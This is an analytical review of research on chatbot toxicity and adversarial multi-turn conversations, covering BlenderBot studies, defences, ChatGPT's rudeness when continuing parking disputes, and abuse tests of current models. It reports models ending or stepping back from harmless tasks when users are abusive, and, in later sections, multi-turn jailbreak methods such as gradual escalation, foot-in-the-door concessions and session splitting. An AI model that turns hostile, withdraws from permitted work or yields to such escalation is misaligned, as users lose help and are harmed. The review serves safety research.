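The chatbot made at least one offensive remark in 79% of the conversations. Some of the chatbots had safety filters and one had instructions to be hostile, so this figure doesn't describe any single model. The chatbot replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

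Offensive replies also became more likely as the conversation went on. In the researchers' statistical model, each further message multiplied the odds of an offensive reply by e^0.14, or about 1.15. Between the chatbot's first reply (message 2) and its last (message 14), the odds grew by a factor of 1.15^12, or a little over 5. If the first reply had a 10% chance of being offensive, the last would have about a 37% chance.

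A longer conversation history may have made the chatbot's replies more offensive, but there are other possible explanations for the rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that people were discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. People's messages also became more offensive during the conversation, which would draw more offensive replies even from a chatbot with no memory. The statistical model included the position of each reply but not the wording of the message before it, so it can't separate these causes. The researchers didn't expect the same rise with users who weren't trying to provoke the chatbot.

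The main chatbot, BlenderBot, also had a very short memory. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and longer version of the paper, reports that BlenderBot trained on at most 128 tokens of conversation. Its replies were at least 20 tokens long, so six of them would almost fill that space even without the user's messages. By the seventh turn, BlenderBot had probably lost the start of the conversation. A history thousands of words long, which is possible with a current chatbot, therefore can't explain why its late replies were worse.

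### Changing the subject

Xu and colleagues' main defence was to reply with a non sequitur whenever a classifier flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply. The program discarded the draft and sent "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", followed by a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087. This reply entered the conversation history in place of the draft, so the chatbot didn't build on an insult of its own.

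The researchers compared defences by having each system write the next reply in 180 of the recorded conversations. BlenderBot alone gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time, compared with 94.4% when it was combined with a classifier trained on the new conversations. People judged only the last reply of each conversation, according to ParlAI's *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* page.

In the notation M(q | H), this test uses a history H that isn't empty, so it is more realistic than a single-turn test. But the history came from conversations with several different chatbots, and nobody could respond to what the new system wrote. An attacker who noticed that insults always led to a change of subject might have tried something subtler. The researchers did test an earlier version of the filter against live attackers, and 9.9% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, compared with 29.4%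 without a filter. They advise against reading much into such comparisons because the attackers' skill varied during the study.

The classifier's success seems to come more from its training examples than from its use of earlier messages. It scored an F1 of 80.8 on the new data, compared with 78.3 for a version given only the last message and 61.5 for the best classifier trained without the new examples. Using six messages also worked no better than using four. Context may matter more in longer conversations, where the cause of an insult can be further back.

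Xu and colleagues also tried to do without a separate filter. Their "baked-in" method replaced replies in the chatbot's training conversations with a change of subject if they were offensive or followed an offensive message. The resulting chatbot gave acceptable replies to 78.3% of the 180 conversations. In an experiment with smaller models, a classifier flagged 0.2% of the baked-in model's replies to Reddit discussions, compared with 6.8% for a model trained with the offensive examples deleted. The researchers' explanation is that their models often copied the user's words, and a model that has never seen abuse hasn't learned a better response to it.

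### Agreeing with an offensive remark

A chatbot can also offend by being too friendly. In one of Xu and colleagues' test conversations, the user said they made fun of old people for being gross. BlenderBot agreed that old people are gross and added that it liked playing with its dogs in the park. With the filter, it offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

Ashutosh Baheti and colleagues studied this behaviour in 2021 with ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads with replies from people and chatbots. Annotators recorded whether each reply was offensive and whether it agreed with an earlier comment. People agreed with 42% of the offensive comments but only 13% of the inoffensive ones. Chatbots learned the same pattern from their training data. DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit discussions, was about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive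 one.

The human pattern likely arises because people who dislike an offensive comment often scroll past it, so the replies come disproportionately from those who share the view. A model trained to predict the next reply learns only from the people who answered. Removing swear words from the data wouldn't correct this, because replies like "I agree" can endorse an offensive comment without swearing.

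### Training chatbots on these conversations

Later researchers used the new conversations to train chatbots as well as to test them. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) wanted more messages that reliably provoke offensive replies, so they trained a model to take an offensive reply and generate a message that could have led to it. They kept a message if at least half of the replies it drew from each of three chatbots were unsafe. They combined these with suitable messages from the Bot-Adversarial conversations to make a collection of 122,692 messages, which they named BAD+.

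The researchers then trained DialoGPT to answer such messages with a non sequitur. On a test set split evenly between more and less provocative messages, the share of unsafe replies fell from 47.5% to 17.4%. Most of the improvement was on the more provocative half, where the share fell from 69.9% to 21.3%. Two classifiers made these judgements, and 86 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand were right.

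But Zhang and colleagues had split the seven-turn conversations in the Bot-Adversarial data into single messages with one reply each, because they noticed that many replies had little to do with what came before. They used these pairs for both training and testing, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the chatbot would still change the subject after several turns of provocation.

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, took a different approach and adjusted the choice of each word. Their method, ADLM, leaves the original model's weights alone and adds a small block of new ones. The block gives every possible next word two scores, one for a non-toxic continuation and one for a toxic continuation. The final score is

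o′ = o + α(o − o_toxic) if o is lower than o_toxic, and o′ = o otherwise

Here o is the non-toxic score and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a word has a non-toxic score of 1 and a toxic score of 3. With α = 1, its final score is 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, so the model becomes less likely to choose it. DExperts, the earlier method with an expert and an anti-expert, works similarly but requires running two extra language models.

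Kwak and colleagues report that ADLM gave safer replies than competing methods on two collections of unsafe dialogues, ToxiChat and DiaSafety. It probably works best when the offence lies in particular words, and less well when a chatbot simply agrees with a slur.

Click, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, had a chatbot generate several replies to the same conversation and trained it to give the toxic ones a lower probability than the acceptable ones. This method is close to the preference tuning that developers use today. It has an advantage over training on other people's text because the model learns from its own mistakes.

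### Triggers that look harmless

Blocking users' toxic messages is an obvious defence against provocation. Two studies from 2022 tested whether less obviously toxic messages could also provoke toxic replies.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) took comments from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and sent them to two chatbots one at a time, with no conversation history. They then picked out the comments that had drawn a toxic reply even though Perspective API rated them non-toxic, and trained GPT-2 to write more like them. Many of these comments were short questions about politics or ethnic groups.

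For each chatbot, GPT-2 wrote a separate set of messages, modelled on ones that had already drawn toxic replies from it. A non-toxic message drew a toxic reply in 2.70% of cases with a small version of BlenderBot and in 23.47% with a chatbot trained on Twitter data. (The paper's conclusion gives the second figure as 23.87%, but its tables and introduction give 23.47%.) The messages written for the Twitter chatbot also worked on three other chatbots, at rates from 3.27% to 8.27%. Messages from ordinary friendly chats drew toxic replies from those three less than 1% of the time.

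These rates depend on Perspective, a classifier that made many mistakes. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of messages and replies themselves, they agreed with only 53% of its toxic labels. It also missed about a third of the texts they considered toxic. The comparison between attack messages and friendly chat is probably more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

Si and colleagues also sent the three chatbots non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. At most 0.23% of these drew a toxic reply, compared with up to 8.27% of the attack messages. So a good result on that test set is weak evidence that a chatbot will avoid toxic replies when someone asks it a question.

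In the other study, *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) had DialoGPT play both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations and attacked at the third turn. Earlier automated attacks used meaningless strings of words, which are easy to detect. In this attack, a program collected single words that tend to lead to toxic text. DialoGPT used these words and the conversation so far to write ten candidate messages, and the program sent one of them.

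The strongest version of the attack sent the most toxic of the ten messages and, according to human raters, drew a toxic reply in about 20% of conversations. Its messages had an average toxicity score of 0.61, so a filter on users' messages would have caught many of them. "Imperceptible" in the title means that the attack fits the conversation, even if it is rude. The version that sent the least toxic message was the least effective of the three tested. All the attacks came at the third turn, so the experiment can't show whether a longer history would have made them more successful.

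Mehrabi and colleagues also designed a defence that stays on the subject:

1. A classifier checks the chatbot's draft. If the draft is toxic, a program finds the word that contributed most to that verdict.
2. A second program finds the word in the attacker's message that did most to produce the toxic word.
3. The chatbot writes a new reply with the attacker's word hidden. If the new reply is still toxic, the program hides another word.

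Hiding one word was almost always enough, and afterwards the classifier found no toxic replies to any of the attacks. But the same classifier had guided the defence. When the researchers tried the method on GPT-2 with RealToxicityPrompts, toxic outputs fell by 81% according to that classifier, 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to a third classifier. The perfect score is therefore probably a large overestimate of the true benefit.

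In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, three people rated each of 27 conversations per defence on a scale from 1 to 3. Hiding words got the highest ratings for fluency and relevance, and most of its relevance ratings were moderate or good. The non sequitur did poorly on relevance. Xu and colleagues found that people enjoyed talking to BlenderBot about as much with the filter as without it, but their participants were having friendly chats, in which the filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies. Mehrabi and colleagues' raters saw conversations in which someone had just attacked the chatbot. A non sequitur does little harm while it is rare, but it will annoy an angry user who wants working code.

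Hiding words would keep the conversation on the code. But this method targets words in the latest message, and it works best when a single word causes the toxic reply. If a user has been hostile for ten turns and then types "Well?", hiding a word in that message would not help.

### Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. It was far more capable than the models in these studies, but users soon published long conversations in which it had become hostile. Microsoft's Bing team wrote on its blog on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company hadn't intended. The team also wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering.

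Two days later, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After the fifth turn, the program cleared the history and the user had to start a new topic. The limit worked whether the trouble came from the history or from persistent users, because it cut both short. It also interrupted people working on long tasks, and within a week Microsoft had raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day.

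## Do current models turn hostile in long hostile conversations?

Mirroring means that a model's tone tends to follow the tone of the person it is answering. If today's chatbots mirror strongly, one that is polite to a calm user may become rude by the end of a long quarrel. ChatGPT wrote threats and obscenities when researchers had it continue other people's arguments. Studies in which chatbots spoke as themselves to abusive users mainly describe calm replies or withdrawal, though the most systematic study didn't check for insults. None of the studies below measured how often a chatbot insults its own user late in a long quarrel. They all measured toxic language or reactions to it, not whether models give in to harmful requests.

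Models can mirror toxicity without a long conversation history. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* examined a selection of highly toxic outputs and found that the kind of toxicity in the prompt often reappeared in the reply. It included only outputs that scored 0.7 or more for toxicity, so it doesn't show how often a toxic prompt gets a civil reply. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had models reply to posts as social media users. Only a small fraction of replies were toxic at first, but toxicity emerged once the researchers supplied some of the user's past comments. The comments were meant to guide the model's imitation, so picking up their tone was part of the task.

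### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper tested ChatGPT 4.0 on five arguments about parking that people had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each step, they gave it the transcript so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by a particular speaker. They then asked it to explain its choice, added the real response to the transcript, and moved on to the next one. The arguments had already happened, so ChatGPT could not inflame or calm them, whereas it could do either with a live user.

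The researchers gave every turn (here, one person's contribution) an impoliteness score:

score = 2 × impolite constructions + impolite words + personal target + scaled length

An impolite construction is a stock pattern for insulting or threatening someone. The personal target adds 1 if the turn directs a negative remark at "you". Scaled length is positive for turns longer than average and negative for shorter ones. Ignoring length, three versions of one insult score as follows.

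| Turn | 2 × constructions | Impolite words | Personal target | Total before length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "fucking idiot" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "you fucking idiot" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In one of the disputes, a man tells a driver that she is going the wrong way and that he'll have her arrested if her car touches him. The threat adds 2 points, "you" adds 1, and the 20-word length adds 1.9, for a total of 4.9. The single word "No" scores −1.3.

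Length has a surprisingly large effect on the score. A 24-word turn gets 2.6 points even if it contains nothing rude, while "Idiot!" as a complete turn would score only about 1.7, because its shortness lowers the score by 1.3 points. Part of any rise in the score could therefore come from longer replies.

The main comparisons between ChatGPT and the people in the videos were these:

| Measure | ChatGPT | People |
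|---|---|---|
| Average impoliteness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns with indirect impoliteness | 27% | 9% |

ChatGPT was less impolite than people overall and used about a third as many impolite words. Their average scores differed by 0.53, with a 95% credible interval of 0.08 to 0.97, meaning that the true difference has a 95% probability of being in that range under the statistical model. This interval comes from a table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.04 to 0.73, which belongs to a different row of that table.

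Tantucci and Culpeper also conclude that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the preceding turn, much as people did. On their measure of matching, people and ChatGPT differed by 0.10, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65. The interval includes both zero and a difference as large as the overall gap between ChatGPT and people, so five disputes are too few to show that the two matched equally well.

The result that attracted the most attention is that ChatGPT became ruder as the disputes went on. Its score rose by 0.08 per turn, or roughly one point every 15 turns. The interval in the main text, 0.1 to 0.14, must be a misprint because it doesn't contain 0.08. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, or a rise of 0.15 to 2.1 points over 15 turns. ChatGPT's replies probably got ruder, but the increase may have been too small for a reader to notice.

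Even if the rise is real, the length of the history may not have caused it. Arguments like these tend to escalate, so ChatGPT was probably answering ruder remarks later on. The regression included the turn number but not the rudeness of each remark. ChatGPT might have replied just as harshly to the same remark at the start of a conversation. Xu and colleagues' experiments with BlenderBot left the same question open.

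Some individual replies were severe. ChatGPT had one speaker call another a "speccy little gobshite" and had the other threaten to scratch his car with a key. These were the speakers' fourth and fifth turns in that dispute, so replies this hostile didn't require a very long conversation.

### Indirect impoliteness

Indirect impoliteness, which Tantucci and Culpeper call "implicational impoliteness", is an insult that the listener has to work out from the context. It includes polite phrases that don't fit the situation, such as thanking someone for ruining your day, and ordinary phrases that are out of place, such as a child telling a parent to be quiet.

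In one dispute, a driver asked what his parking had to do with the other man. The man's real answer was full of obscenities, while ChatGPT's version was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate", which implies that the driver isn't. When the driver threatened him, ChatGPT replied, "real tough guy, aren't you?"

The impoliteness score doesn't count sarcasm like this, so the gap of 0.53 probably overstates how much more civil ChatGPT was than the people. A toxicity classifier would have similar trouble, especially if given the reply without the rest of the argument. Detoxification that mainly suppresses rude words could therefore leave a chatbot hostile even though it scores well.

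Tantucci and Culpeper interpret ChatGPT's sarcasm as a way to retaliate while limiting the conflict. That may be right, but sarcasm isn't necessarily milder than open abuse. They cite earlier work by Culpeper in which people rated unconventional insults as more impolite than conventional ones, other things being equal. ChatGPT also used sarcasm where the real speaker had been civil. One woman who joined a dispute said "Excuse me" and asked a man to move, but ChatGPT's line for her began "Jesus, get a grip".

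### Writing a character's lines or speaking as an assistant

An obvious objection to treating these results as evidence about chatbots and their users is that the prompt asked what a particular angry person would plausibly say next. A screenwriter who writes a convincing insult hasn't insulted anyone. An accurate continuation of a worsening argument will also get worse, so on this view the rise in impoliteness shows that ChatGPT is good at predicting what angry people say.

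ChatGPT's explanations support the objection. It referred to the speakers by letter, as an outside analyst would, and wrote that "C has two main options", to escalate or to justify his action. It also sometimes asked for confirmation that the material was for an academic project and wouldn't cause real harm. Tantucci and Culpeper reply that they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, never to reproduce the human conversations. But the prompt named the person whose response ChatGPT had to supply, so it wasn't responding as itself.

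The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT's safety training didn't stop it from writing abuse for a character in a quarrel. That still matters for products in which chatbots play characters. The study doesn't support the claim in Lancaster University's press release about it, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", because ChatGPT's weights didn't change during the disputes and the researchers measured its wording, not its motives.

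A better test would use the same hostile history but have the model answer as an assistant under attack. Tantucci and Culpeper mention a 2025 study by Quan and Chen that was closer to this. In that study, ChatGPT 4.0 engaged less with impolite prompts than with polite ones, but was not clearly impolite itself.

Guey and colleagues ran a larger test in July 2026, with 48 five-turn conversations for each of eight models. In each conversation, the user became increasingly abusive during a harmless task. The next table shows what the models did in their fifth reply. A model "ended" the conversation if it said it wouldn't continue and offered no way to resume. It "stepped back" if it paused or withdrew without ruling out further help.

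| Model | Ended | Stepped back | Did some work on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% |

Most of these models reacted to abuse by doing less work. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available, but did work in only 7 of its 48 final replies. Gemini's closing messages were typically short, such as "I will leave the conversation here", and never objected to the user's tone. Only GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually kept working.

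No model ended a conversation in the first three turns. Four of 384 replies did so at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. The increase may be due to accumulated abuse or to the fifth message itself, which was the most abusive. The researchers didn't test that message on a model with no history, so they can't separate the two explanations. In a smaller comparison on two of the tasks, a user who was persistently frustrated but not insulting got a final refusal in 1 of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 for the abusive user.

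The study doesn't show that the models stayed polite, because Guey and colleagues had no category for insulting the user. A sarcastic reply that also fixed the code would count as work. They have published all the replies, so other researchers could check them for direct and indirect insults.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) also provides some evidence from real people. It describes chatbots that talked to users who had posted toxic comments and encouraged them to reflect on their behaviour. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing and attempted jailbreaks. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection, and many of the hostile participants gave up. The researchers concluded this from reading the conversations, not from scoring each turn for toxicity. Because many participants left, few of these exchanges can have become long quarrels.

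### Toxicity in shared conversations

Records of ordinary use could show whether hostile users get hostile replies outside an experiment. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through share links. They scored the messages with Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, which also flags sexual and violent content. The table gives the share of messages each classifier flagged.

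| Chatbot | Detoxify, model messages | Detoxify, user messages | OpenAI, model messages | OpenAI, user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| All | 1.6% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

The two classifiers differ on which chatbot is the most toxic. Detoxify ranked Claude first, well ahead of Grok, while OpenAI's service flagged Grok about twice as often as Claude. Overall, Detoxify flagged users' messages far more often than models' messages, but OpenAI's service flagged models' messages slightly more often.

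Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, following earlier work on chat records. The more common threshold is 0.5, so many of the flagged messages may be only slightly rude or not rude at all.

Claude's figures also come from only 946 conversations. Detoxify flagged at least one Claude reply in 4.8% of them, or about 45 conversations. Since 6.4% of all Claude's replies were flagged, those conversations must have averaged around six flagged replies each. A few long conversations, perhaps sessions of explicit fiction, could therefore have put Claude at the top of the list. Messages from all five chatbots also scored higher on average for obscenity (0.014) than for insults (0.008), which suggests that much of the toxicity wasn't abuse of the user.

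To test for mirroring, Yan and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the user's messages and of the model's messages in each conversation, then compared the two averages across conversations using Spearman's correlation. This runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when ranking the conversations by user toxicity gives the same order as ranking them by model toxicity. Across the five chatbots, it was between 0.45 and 0.66 with Detoxify and between 0.45 and 0.63 with OpenAI's service.

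These correlations are fairly strong, but most messages in the collection are harmless. Ranking gives the difference between two tiny scores about as much weight as the difference between a mild remark and a vicious one, so the correlations could reflect small differences in vocabulary between thousands of civil conversations. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was only 0.30 for ChatGPT with Detoxify, which means the users' average toxicity accounted for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in the model's. With OpenAI's service, Pearson's correlation for ChatGPT was higher, at 0.53.

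Yan and colleagues write that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic responses, but a correlation between averages can't establish this. Averaging discards the order of the messages, so a user who swore after a rude reply looks the same as one who swore first. The topic can also raise both scores. If someone asks for a translation of an obscene song, the request and the translation will both contain obscenities even though neither side is being rude.

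Requests of this kind may account for much of the correlation. In the public chat records that Zeng and colleagues searched, OpenAI's service had flagged some messages for harassment or hate even though they contained none of the researchers' listed phrases. Only about 8% of a sample of these messages attacked the assistant. Most of the others asked for toxic material, such as racist jokes, and supplying that is a different failure from insulting the user.

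Chatbots are also hard to compare because they attract different users. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of opening messages flagged for harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models. After the first reply, the range narrowed to between 0.34% and 2.26%. A chatbot may therefore have a high toxicity rate in *SHARECHAT* because it receives more requests for toxic text.

Shared conversations are also a selected sample. People may avoid publishing chats in which they behaved badly but be eager to publish ones in which the chatbot did. The first tendency seems stronger overall. With OpenAI's service, the toxicity rate in *SHARECHAT* was 2.9% for users and 3.2% for models, compared with 6.05% and 5.18% in WildChat, whose users agreed to have their chats recorded in return for free access. We can't tell from these totals how selection affects the correlation.

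Finally, few of the conversations were long. They averaged 4.62 turns, with a median of 2. Yan and colleagues didn't report whether the correlation was stronger in longer conversations.

### Models with instructions to harass someone

A chatbot can also be hostile because its instructions call for it. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model play a harasser, with an assigned role and goal, and another play the victim. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each conversation began with a message from a collection of machine-written harassment, and a language model judged the messages for insults and other kinds of abuse.

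With only the role and goal, the judge found harassment in the first five messages of 64% of Llama's conversations and 39% of Gemini's. It also classed 11% of messages in Llama's conversations and 25% in Gemini's as refusals.

The next table shows the share of messages at each position that contained an insult. For the last row, Gemini also received an earlier harassing dialogue as "memory".

| Condition | Message 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
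|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, role only | 41% | 1% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemini, role only | 8% | 3% | 13% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini, role and harassing dialogue | 48% | 3% | 71% | 10% | 73% |

The figures go up and down, apparently because the harasser wrote the odd-numbered messages and the victim wrote the even-numbered ones. Padhi and colleagues say Llama started out toxic and then calmed down. But Llama's first figure was about 41% in every version of the experiment without fine-tuning, as we'd expect if the judge was scoring the supplied opening message. Llama's own insults would then begin at message 3, and they hardly changed between messages 3 and 5. Gemini's insults didn't clearly rise either when it was given only the role.

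Padhi and colleagues also report that Gemini escalated in the version with the harassing dialogue, with insults rising from 48% to 73%. Adding the dialogue raised the share of Gemini conversations with at least one insult from 27% to 98%, which is some of the clearest evidence that a hostile history can change a model's language. Yet the same treatment left Llama at 51%. The dialogue was also part of Gemini's instructions, where it may have served as an example of how to play the role. A user's insults during an ordinary chat might have much less influence.

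The models insulted people much more often than they harassed them sexually or attacked their race, culture or sexuality. With the role only, the shares of conversations containing each kind of abuse were:

| Kind of abuse | Llama | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 51% | 27% |
| Heated or vulgar attacks ("flaming") | 39% | 16% |
| Attacks on race, culture or sexuality | 9% | 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 0.5% | 0.6% |

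Padhi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that developers have concentrated on suppressing sexual and racial abuse because it does the most damage to their reputations. This is plausible, and it would mean that current safety training is weakest against ordinary rudeness. But some of the difference probably comes from the scenarios, since sexual harassment fits only some of them and an insult fits almost any quarrel. When Gemini was given the harassing dialogue, it insulted the victim in nearly every conversation, but sexual harassment still appeared in only 4%.

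Turn-by-turn results such as these also depend on the judge. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of news comments at different depths in a discussion. With each level of replies, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points in the human ratings but rose by 0.93 points in those from Anthropic's Haiku and 1.24 in those from Sonnet. Most of the error came from harmless comments, which the models flagged as toxic more often at deeper levels. In Haiku's ratings, toxicity rose by 4.7 points from the first comment to the fifth level of replies, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments were toxic. People wrote these comments, but a language model that judges chatbot replies in a long conversation could make the same mistake. Ratings from text classifiers such as Detoxify showed no false rise, though one classifier exaggerated the fall.

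### Rewriting toxic conversations in Chinese

A model might also do worse with conversations because toxicity is harder to recognise in them. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on text detoxification. The models had to remove abuse from other people's words while keeping the emotion, so that an angry complaint would still sound angry. Nobody insulted the models, and the test didn't measure the toxicity of their replies to users.

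The researchers trained a classifier to decide whether each rewritten text was still toxic. The table shows what share of the texts passed, for single-turn and multi-turn dialogues.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen-Max | 77% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 41% |

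Most of the 17 models did worse on multi-turn dialogues than on the other texts, but DeepSeek-R1 did equally well on both. The multi-turn results are imprecise because only about 34 of the 1,556 texts (2.19%) were multi-turn, so one text changes a model's result by almost three percentage points. GPT-4o succeeded on 18 of the 34, or 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 69%. Its drop from 80% is therefore probably real, but the order of the models on the multi-turn texts could easily change with a larger sample.

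The longer dialogues may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to context. They all came from a collection of cyberbullying sessions, while the single-turn texts came from three different collections. They also seem to have contained more abuse. GPT-4o removed 94% of the marked toxic words from single-turn texts and 88% from multi-turn ones, but the share of texts with no marked words left fell more sharply, from 96% to 74%, because a model has more chances to miss a toxic word in a text that contains several.

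## What forms do adversarial conversations take?

A user can steer a chatbot towards an unwanted reply without being hostile. The conversations that researchers have studied exploit five main weaknesses:

- the tendency to answer hostility in kind;
- gradual movement from a harmless subject to a harmful one;
- small concessions that make a larger one more likely;
- a role that the model is playing;
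- the difficulty of recognising a goal that the attacker has spread over several harmless-looking messages.

A single conversation can combine several of these forms. Apart from the research on hostility and roles, most of the evidence is about chatbots complying with harmful requests rather than producing toxic language.

### Classifying attacks by intent

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), classified 45 methods of jailbreaking a model over several turns. They focused on how the attacker organises a harmful goal:

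- **Dialogue escalation:** earlier messages create a context in which a later harmful request seems reasonable.
- **Strategy refinement:** the attacker keeps the same goal but plans or revises the route towards it.
- **Trajectory branching:** the attacker explores several related versions of a conversation and uses the results of one to guide the others.
- **Session splitting:** the attacker divides the goal among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

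A method can belong to more than one category. Two reviewers who coded the methods agreed on 40 of the 45.

These categories describe what the attacker does, while the five forms describe what makes the model fail. Li and colleagues' scheme has no category for hostility, because they define an attack by its harmful goal and an angry user may not have one. None of the five forms corresponds to strategy refinement or trajectory branching, because an attacker could use either to improve almost any kind of conversation.

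The next table compares the two classifications. The last column gives the minimum a monitor would have to read to notice the problem. Li and colleagues analyze escalation and splitting, and the entries for hostility and roles follow the same reasoning.

| Form | Nearest category | What a monitor must read |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | None | Often the latest message, sometimes the whole conversation |
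| Gradual movement | Dialogue escalation | The whole conversation |
| Small concessions | Dialogue escalation | The whole conversation |
| Assigned role | None of its own | The conversation and any opening instructions |
| Spread-out intent | Dialogue escalation or session splitting | The whole conversation, or several linked ones |

Li and colleagues conclude that safety checks limited to one turn are "structurally insufficient". This follows if no single turn contains enough evidence, but they didn't test any monitors. In many attacks the model's final reply contains the harmful material, so checking that reply could work even where checking the user's message fails. Checking the final reply would help much less against an attacker who collects individually harmless pieces from several replies.

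### Hostility that invites a reply in kind

With each turn of a hostile conversation, the model receives a longer record of the quarrel. People's quarrels often continue with another insult, so a model trained on them may produce one too. A check on only the latest message will catch many of the user's insults, but it can't predict whether the model will answer rudely. It will also miss a mild message such as "Well?" after a long argument.

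This form can produce toxic language, as when ChatGPT wrote threats for the speakers in the parking disputes. But hostility doesn't always escalate. In the debates about Bangla slurs in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, escalation averaged only 1.04 out of 5, and 99.52% of the 3,110 dialogues reached some resolution. Models introduced new slurs in 0.68% of the dialogues, or about 21, where they used 57 derogatory terms that weren't in the prompts.

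The model that opened the debate, cast as the aggressor, was the first to calm things down in 86.69% of dialogues, and its opponent was first in 12.83%. The researchers think safety training teaches a model to apologise when someone accuses it, but leaves a model in the victim's position freer to continue the dispute. The difference may instead come from speaking first, since the aggressor always opened the debate. If the researchers are right, a chatbot should tend to back down when a user accuses it of being useless. However, the debates were between models, so they can't confirm this for human users.

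### Gradual movement from harmless to harmful

In one form, the user starts with an ordinary question, and the model answers it. Each later message builds on the answers so far. By the time the user makes the harmful request, much of the conversation is the model's own helpful writing about the subject, so the request looks like a small next step. It may not even name what the user wants. For example, the user might just write "Continue", which is harmless by itself and can only be understood from the previous reply.

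*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) gives Crescendo, developed by Mark Russinovich and colleagues, as an example of an attack in which no single turn looks unsafe. Li and colleagues tested a similar gradual approach on four models and compared it with repeating the harmful request in slightly different words. On GPT-4o, the gradual approach succeeded for 71% of goals and repetition for 18%. The gradual approach also did much better on the other three models, so persistence alone doesn't explain its success.

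That experiment measured harmful compliance, so it can't show that a friendly conversation will drift into insults.

### Small concessions that build on each other

A model may also be more likely to grant a request if it has already granted a milder one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique when people use it on each other. The topic of the conversation doesn't have to change much, because the earlier concession serves as a precedent.

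This technique has produced toxic language, at least on request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of the two test requests was for the model to insult the user. Persuasion raised compliance with that request from 28.1% to 67.4% on average, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*. To test the principle of commitment, Meincke and colleagues first got the model to use a milder insult, which made it more willing to use a harsher one. However, the user had asked for the insult, which is very different from a chatbot insulting someone who wants help with an ordinary task.

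The follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), measured only harmful compliance. It used 126,000 conversations in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were asked for help making regulated substances. When the model had first answered a milder, related request, compliance rose from 47% to 83%. This was the largest increase for any of the seven principles, which together raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

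In the published example of this technique, the final request is identical with and without the earlier concession. A check of the final request alone would give the same result in both cases, even though the model behaved very differently.

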